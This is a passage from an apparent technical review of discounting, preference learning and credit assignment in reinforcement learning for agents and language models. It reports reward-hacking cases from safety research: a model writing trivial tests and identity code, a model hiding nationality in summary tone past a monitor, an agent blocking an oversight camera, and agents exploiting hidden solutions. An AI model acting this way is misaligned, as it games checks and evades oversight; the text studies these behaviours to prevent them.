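To test the two models, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and spent 1 or 2 on fuel at each step. There were also small gains for coins and losses for roadblocks. Before comparing the clips, participants learned these amounts as sums of money and drove the van themselves. Of the 143 participants, 50 passed the checks on understanding and attention, and those 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

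| Preference model | Average loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits people's choices better than partial return does, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Stronger evidence for regret comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

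Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the choices and trained policies on those rewards. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. Using only the first 1,437 preferences, the partial-return model led to policies worse than random driving, so the experimenters collected the rest with clips chosen specifically to improve its results.

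How people judge may depend on their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only events shown in the clip, which should push people towards partial return. Even so, the credit people gave for progress on Enduro looks more like a judgement about the future. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route difficult to work out, so their test was not easy for the regret model. But a small grid with known rewards is still far simpler than most tasks where engineers need human judgement.

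### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by partial return, the network approximates the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), rather than a reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

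Using an exact advantage as a reward is harmless. The best possible total from any state is 0, so a training algorithm that looks ahead adds γ × 0 to the value of each action, and γ has no effect on the best policy. In the two-loop task, a person who judges with a discount factor of 0.9 in effect gives going left once an advantage of −0.31 and going right an advantage of 0. An agent trained on those numbers goes right even with γ = 0, because the person's judgement already includes the reward that arrives four steps later.

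The agent therefore doesn't need to plan and can take the action with the highest learned advantage, which Knox and colleagues recommend as the simpler method. If an engineer runs reinforcement learning on the advantage anyway, the agent at least learns faster than with the true reward, because the advantage immediately reflects how much reward each action loses in the long term.

Errors in the learned advantage can do more damage. Equal-length comparisons do not determine the overall level of the learned values, so the best action in a state may have a value above or below 0. Suppose every value is 0.1 too high. An agent that treats the values as rewards without discounting can gain 0.2 each time it steps back and forth between two states, and it will do so forever instead of finishing the task. If every value is 0.1 too low, wandering lowers the agent's total reward, and the agent may end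 the task when it should continue.

Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grids, with choices generated by the regret model. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the change went in the direction they had predicted from the highest total the agent could collect by going round a loop. Adding clips that continue past the end of a task, with zero reward, moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem completely, since adding a constant to every action's advantage in a state doesn't change which action has the highest.

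Their 2023 paper applies the same reasoning to chat models, whose training often treats each reply as a separate task with γ = 0. Setting γ to 0 looks arbitrary if people's choices reflect rewards, but it makes no difference if those choices reflect advantages.

### Learning the policy without a reward

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and learn the policy directly from comparisons, with no reward, value function or reinforcement learning. They assume that people judge by regret and that the best policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, like the one in soft actor-critic. Under that assumption,

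A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s),

where π* is the best policy and α sets the size of the bonus. An action with a large disadvantage is one that the best policy rarely takes. The engineer can therefore replace the unknown advantages in the regret model with the log-probabilities of the policy being trained. For each segment, define

L = Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where t is 0 for the first step. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then 1/(1 + exp(α(L₂ − L₁))), and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

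Suppose α = 1 and γ = 1, and each clip has two steps. If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the actions in the preferred clip, their product is 0.30. If it assigns 0.3 and 0.2 to the actions in the other clip, their product is 0.06. The predicted probability that the person chooses the preferred clip is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.06), or about 83%. Training raises this probability by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other clip.

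The algorithm still uses a discount factor, but it has little effect within a clip. Lowering it to 0.9 changes the 83% figure to 82%. The long horizon comes from the assumption that the person has already taken later consequences into account. The algorithm never estimates the value of one state from the value of the next, so it also avoids the long chains of estimates based on other estimates that caused problems in the offline goal-reaching experiments.

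Working with probabilities also solves the problem of the undetermined constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1 and the policy can't raise all its log-probabilities together. Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, the method recovers the best policy for the person's hidden reward. With limited data, many policies can fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data, so in practice the method needs extra restrictions.

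One way to add a restriction is to penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy π₀. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the loss for this case, in which log(π/π₀) replaces log π.

Hejna and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. It matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons for each stretch of behaviour, it did better than those methods on five of six tasks. However, its guarantee depends on the assumption that people can judge regret. If a clip ends before a mistake becomes apparent and the person doesn't foresee it, the policy learns to repeat the mistake.

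### Approval in place of a long horizon

Relying on human foresight can also be a deliberate safety measure. An agent with a long horizon may find a plan that earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent hacks that need several steps. The agent learns to maximize only the reward for its current action, which amounts to setting γ = 0, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

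A MONA agent maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

In MONA, the overseer's prediction replaces the discounted value of the next state, which an ordinary agent learns from experience. If the prediction equals the true optimal value of the next state, the MONA agent behaves the same way as the ordinary agent. If it equals the value of following some expert's policy from that state on, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

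An overseer's approval can be somewhat inaccurate without changing what the agent does. In the two-loop task at γ = 0.9, the discounted future value is 3.20 after going right and 1.89 after going left. Going left also earns an immediate reward of 1, so the totals are 3.20 for right and 2.89 for left. An overseer who supplies these future values can underrate going right by up to 0.31 and the agent will still go right.

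Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The code scored well on the model's own tests but badly on a hidden set. The MONA model received the same rewards, but the score for the code did not influence how it learned to write tests. It wrote better code than the ordinarily trained model, even though its measured reward was lower.

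In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best score without using nationality was 0.4. The ordinary model scored well above this by writing more negative summaries for one nationality. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced its score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

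A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this penalty probably didn't cause the ordinary model to hide nationality. When the experimenters accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, the model still encoded nationality indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted the agent to deliver only one box, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then deliver both. The MONA agent delivered one box. When the experimenters added random errors to the approval, a somewhat longer horizon gave the best results, because it was long enough for the agent to finish the task but too short for it to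 discover that it could block the camera. An agent that initially blocked the camera every time stopped doing so after training with MONA.

### What approval costs and where it fails

MONA prevents an agent from learning plans that the overseer doesn't understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. The experiments don't measure this loss, because none of the three settings contained a good strategy that the overseer couldn't recognise. In the loan task, all the reward that the MONA agent missed came from using nationality.

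The evidence is limited in other ways. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. In the longer grid task, the experimenters calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which a real overseer wouldn't have. A fourth experiment, in which agents could collude in repeated auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

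MONA also does nothing to prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could still hardcode the expected answer for each test. An agent may also gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough to evaluate, and it is unclear how small that is for a very capable system.

A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that multi-step hacks won't occur. An agent can take the first step of a hack because that step looks good for other reasons. Longer horizons generally earn more reward, but Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91 while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained myopically might still learn to pursue goals of its own. Setting γ to 0 removes a training incentive to plan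 ahead, but a model may have learned to plan in some other way.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA only for systems more capable than those of early 2025. People could usually detect and correct hacks by the early 2025 systems, but a hack by a more capable system might go unnoticed.

### How much of the outcome people should see

One remedy for poor foresight is to show people longer clips. If two clips start in the same state, run to the end of a task and involve no chance, partial return and regret give the same predictions, because no reward follows the end. But longer clips take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip and less informative per frame. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had asked people to rank whole episodes, in less than ten times the human time.

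A single choice between two long episodes also gives little information about which actions made the difference. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, studies learning from such choices when raters differ in competence. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities, and uses estimates of each rater's competence to set how much it learns from their answers. This helps when some raters are noisier than others. It would help less if all of them overlooked the same delayed harm, because they would consistently give the same wrong answers.

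In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulation of an action's consequences before they judge it. They wanted to stop chat models from flattering users, which can please a rater at first but turn out badly later. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can reintroduce multi-step hacks. They tested a version of such feedback in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and using the resulting score as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

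Simulated outcomes help when people misjudge a single action but can recognise a bad result, while approval in advance helps when a result can look good for the wrong reasons. Compromises between the two include having the overseer finish the task in a simulator or using a prediction market to estimate how useful an action will be. Training becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on what the agent achieves. If the overseer plays out every episode in the real environment and reports the final reward, this fully restores the long horizon.

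## Training language models without discounting

A language model's reward commonly comes from human comparisons or from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. In both cases the model usually gets an outcome reward, a single number at the end of its answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers commonly set γ to 1 for such training because every answer has a finite length.

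When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of the reasons for discounting from the first section don't apply. The undiscounted return is finite because every answer ends. If the return is a single reward of 0 or 1, its variance is at most 0.25 however long the answer is. Many of the algorithms never update one value estimate from another, so they don't need a contraction.

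In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the two algorithms that dominate current practice, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same credit.

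Discount factors that are common elsewhere in reinforcement learning would strongly favor quick guesses over long, correct answers in language model training. With γ = 0.99 per token and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens has a discounted value of about 0.00004. A guess after ten tokens that is right one time in a hundred has an expected discounted value of about 0.009, roughly 200 times as much.

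### Rewarding shorter reasoning

A γ much closer to 1 can still be useful, because long reasoning costs time and money. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with the reward

R = γᴷ × correctness + format,

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, correctness is 1 or 0, and format is a separate reward for laying out the answer properly. The tokens of the final answer don't count towards K. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

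As in the earlier tasks with a goal, when γ is close enough to 1, an optimal policy maximizes the probability of success first and speed second. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for reasoning, every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. The theorem doesn't limit the length of wrong answers, because they earn no reward at any length.

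How close γ must be to 1 depends on how the possible ways of reasoning differ in length and accuracy. Suppose one takes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while another takes 400 tokens and is right 85% of the time. The more accurate one has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.9999. Ayoub and colleagues choose γ by lowering it for as long as accuracy on the training problems does not fall. They also penalise large changes to the policy, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

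The table shows results for two models on four sets of maths and science problems. "Before" means training with γ = 1, and "after" means training with the discount.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
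| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers got shorter in every case, by 14% to 43%. The pattern was the same for two smaller models tested on GSM8K and a harder set called MATH. Their answers were 13% to 22% shorter, and their accuracy was within 0.3 points of that of the undiscounted models.

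The gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two more correct answers. The theorem doesn't predict such gains, because training with γ = 1 already optimises for the highest accuracy. If the gains are real, they must come from easier learning or better generalisation. In another experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lowering γ too far shortened the answers but also reduced accuracy.

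A discount can also apply to the updates without changing the objective. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) gives less weight to tokens that follow uncertain ones, but only in answers that score below the group's mean. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model ended at 84.6% with or without this discount. A smaller model reached 68.6% with it and 66.0% without it, a difference within the margins of error.

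### Discounting agents that act in turns

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with agents that use tools over many turns. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across simulated apps and automatic checks decide whether it has succeeded. Each turn's credit had two parts: the score of the whole attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, and the return from that turn onward. Only the second part used γ.

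They call the effect of discounting a "length tax". Each turn the agent adds delays every later reward by one turn, so the credit that earlier turns get from those rewards is multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.95, each added turn cuts that credit by 5%, whether the turn was wasted or checked something important.

Suppose two attempts both succeed, one in 20 turns and the other in 40, and the only reward is 1 at the end. At γ = 0.95, the first turn has a return of 0.38 in the shorter attempt and 0.14 in the longer one, so training favours the shorter attempt. At γ = 1, both returns are 1. Among real training groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of groups at γ = 0.95. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the shortest attempt had the highest average in 5% to 16% of groups.

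Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the share of tasks completed from 71.5% to 68.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2% to 68.2% for the 9-billion one and from 78.7% to 65.1% for the 35-billion one. The next table breaks down the results for the two smaller models.

| Model and tasks | Completed, γ = 1 | Completed, γ = 0.95 | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 93.3% | 92.6% | 18.4 | 15.5 |
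| 4B, medium | 73.8% | 69.0% | 23.9 | 20.2 |
| 4B, hard | 20.2% | 17.9% | 33.7 | 29.3 |
| 9B, easy | 95.2% | 88.6% | 16.4 | 14.0 |
| 9B, medium | 78.7% | 64.8% | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| 9B, hard | 19.4% | 9.8% | 31.2 | 24.1 |

The 4B model's losses fell on medium and hard tasks, with almost no change on easy ones. The 9B model also lost 6.6 points on easy tasks, so Ma and colleagues' conclusion that easy tasks were almost unaffected does not hold for that model.

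The default γ can also distort comparisons between algorithms. GiGPO, which compares steps taken from similar states, uses γ = 0.95 by default. With the 35B model, it completed 57.0% of tasks at that setting and 74.4% at γ = 1. Most of its shortfall at the default setting came from the discount factor rather than the algorithm itself.

### Why the two results differ

Ayoub and colleagues' theorem guarantees shorter answers without a loss of accuracy only when γ is close enough to 1. They searched for a γ that met this condition in training, while Ma and colleagues tried only 0.95 and 1. At 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 turns, but the hard tasks took more than 30. A γ of 0.999 per turn would reduce a reward 40 turns away by only 4%. It might therefore still discourage wasted turns without making the agent skip necessary ones, though neither paper tests this.

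A model can often skip some of its reasoning and still reach the right answer, but an agent asked to change three alarms has to make all three changes, and it may need to look up information first. A penalty on every turn therefore penalizes necessary steps as well as wasted ones.

The two papers also apply γ differently. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a whole answer by γᴷ, so the discount is part of the objective and every token still gets the same credit. In the AppWorld experiments, γ affects only how credit varies between turns, and the score for the whole attempt stays undiscounted, so these two parts of the credit favour different behaviour.

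The trade of success for speed that discounting encourages doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the 9B model trained with discounting did worse on hard tasks even by a discounted measure. Its discounted success on these tasks at γ = 0.95, calculated from the mean turn counts in the table, is roughly 0.028, compared with 0.039 after undiscounted training. These figures are rough because the turn counts include failed attempts. One possible explanation is that a single network learns all the tasks, so a habit of finishing early that helps on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

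### Working out which steps mattered

With γ = 1 and a single outcome reward, the algorithm can't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, and if all attempts at a task fail, it learns nothing from them. Discounting varies the credit, but only by distance from the reward. Several recent methods instead assign credit by what each step contributed.

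Ma and colleagues propose ProCredit, which runs the task's checks after every turn and rewards the change in the share that pass. In one example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. An agent that moves the alarm but switches off only one of the others fails the task, though it passes two of the three checks. Each of the two turns that changed an alarm correctly earns 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17.

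With γ = 1, each turn's return includes all progress from that turn onward. In the example, reading the list of alarms and moving the alarm each have a return of 0.33, switching off the other alarm has 0.17, and wrongly declaring the task complete has 0. Reading the list changes nothing but still gets credit, which is sensible because the agent needs the information. However, a pointless query at the same stage would get the same credit.

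With the 4B model, ProCredit completed 71.5% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for GRPO and 67.5% for the best method that used only final outcomes. Adding the share of checks passed at the end to the whole attempt's score gave 65.4%, so the timing of the credit seems to matter. With the 35B model, the advantage over the best outcome-only method shrank to 0.2 points on the same test, but it was larger on a harder test. A bigger model fails less often, so partial credit has less to add. ProCredit needs checks that can run before the task is finished.

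Where no such checks exist, a critic can predict whether the agent will succeed, but ordinary critics do this badly in long tasks. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) showed this by restarting an agent from the same point, trying different actions and playing out each one several times. Far from the end of a task, the critic's ranking of the actions was close to chance.

The SCALE method trains the critic to predict the probability of success as well as the return. An action's basic credit is the change in that probability. If the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.4, the first action gets 0.2 and the second gets −0.3. SCALE also adds later changes to an action's credit, with less weight on more distant ones, and reduces the total when the predictions are unreliable. The success credit has no discount factor γ, although the weights on later changes have a somewhat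 similar effect. The return estimate is still discounted.

With the Qwen3 8B model on AppWorld, the average success rate was 26.7% for PPO and 49.1% for SCALE. The success credit accounts for only part of this improvement. When Liu and colleagues trained the critic to predict success but didn't use the predictions for credit, the agent still reached 44.0%. Without the success prediction, it reached 39.9%, even though this version should have been close to PPO, so some of the improvement seems to come from other differences between the two set-ups.

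A third approach uses a language model to explain outcomes. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026), the model reads a record of the episode and identifies the earlier events that led to each result, with a weight for each event. The algorithm then moves the reward to those events without changing the total, and it can repeat the process to move reward to even earlier events. In Crafter, a survival game, the algorithm first moved a final reward of 4 to collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone. It then moved some of that reward to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the later achievements possible.

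Corcoll and colleagues compared this with LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to redistribute reward. The two scored similarly when Crafter episodes lasted at most 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps the new method scored about twice as high. PPO with the unaltered final reward stayed near the level of a random policy. The experiments covered games and recommendation systems, not language models that use tools. The method also depends on the language model's prior knowledge, and it did worse than training on the original step-by-step rewards when the records identified videos only by anonymous codes.

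Redistribution preserves the undiscounted total, but training may still discount the new rewards. At γ = 0.99, moving a reward 500 steps earlier increases its weight in the return from the start of the episode about 150-fold. If rewards move further in some episodes than in others, the episodes' ranking by discounted return can change.

Other researchers use different kinds of judgement to assign credit to each step. *DRACO* (2026) uses a language model to identify the steps that made an attempt pass or fail each item on a marking scheme. *RELACE* (2026) compares an action's score with and without knowledge of the outcome. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes the scores from a ready-made decision model, which can score steps differently even when every attempt fails. *My FAULT* (2026) points out that learned step rewards invite reward hacking, and proposes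 keeping the final outcome as the trusted signal and limiting how much credit any step can get.

### Comparing whole conversations

Conversations have the same problem, because a reply that looks good by itself can make the rest of the conversation worse. A tutor who gives away the answer may please a student at once but teach less than one who asks a question. People who compare single replies have to predict how each one will affect the rest of the conversation.

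In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) instead train models on comparisons between complete conversations. For problems small enough to represent in a table, they prove that their algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, a neural-network version outperformed methods that learn from single replies. In another environment, where the reward was known, it matched an agent trained on that reward despite learning only from comparisons.

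A judgement made at the end of a finite conversation needs no discount factor. But as with other comparisons of long episodes, a single choice between conversations doesn't show which replies led to it.

### Sessions that do not reset

Coding assistants and personal agents increasingly work through one task after another in the same session. Their files, notes and conversation history carry over, so a mistake in one task can affect the next. This weakens the argument that γ = 1 is safe because the episode ends.

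Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, measured how well agents cope with this. They gave agents up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 software tasks in a row, then compared the results with those from a fresh session for each task. On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same either way, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower when it did the tasks in a row.

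All three models did less work per task in long sessions, partly because they reused scripts they had written earlier. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the agent kept using it without checking whether there were more. Across the three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked they had everything. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents found the official solutions in the software's hidden history. They did the same on later tasks and reached a 100% success rate by the third. The exploit never appeared in fresh sessions.

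Froger and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, for long sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, starts from a recorded session of about 100,000 tokens and has the model continue with six more tasks. The training used only personal-assistant tasks. The table shows the success rates on the software tasks, which this training did not include.

| Training | Fresh sessions | Long sessions | Difference |
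|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a recorded session | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no recorded session | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practising after a long history. Adding the sequence of six tasks raised accuracy only slightly, but it cut the agent's output tokens by 21% to 41% across the three test sets.

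Seq-RL doesn't discount by delay. The reward for the work on each task is 85% of that task's score plus 15% of the mean score on the later tasks in the sequence. When Froger and colleagues removed the later tasks' scores from the reward, the success rate on software tasks in long sessions fell from 42.0% to 39.1%. The margins of error overlap, so they call this limited evidence that rewarding later success helps.

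They didn't test an average-reward objective, which can favour different behaviour from Seq-RL. Suppose a shortcut on the first of six tasks raises the chance of success on that task by 10 percentage points but lowers it by 5 points on each of the other five. The average over all six falls by 2.5 points. Under the Seq-RL reward, the agent gains 8.5 points from the first task and loses only 0.75 for the others, so it takes the shortcut. Seq-RL also gives the agent no incentive to consider anything after the sixth task.

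An average-reward objective would count all later tasks, but the designer would have to decide what to average over. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks in 20 turns each earns 0.035 per turn, while one that succeeds on 80% in 40 turns each earns 0.02. Average reward per turn therefore favours the faster, less reliable agent, much as discounting does. That preference makes sense if more work is always waiting. If tasks arrive slowly enough for either agent to keep up, success per task is the better measure.

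Permanent mistakes are also a problem, because the simpler average-reward methods assume that the agent can recover from anything it does. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents on phones that aren't fully reset after each episode, gives the example of social media posts, which resetting the phone can't undo. Its first experiments still reset the phones occasionally, because leftover changes could otherwise make a limited set of tasks trivial.
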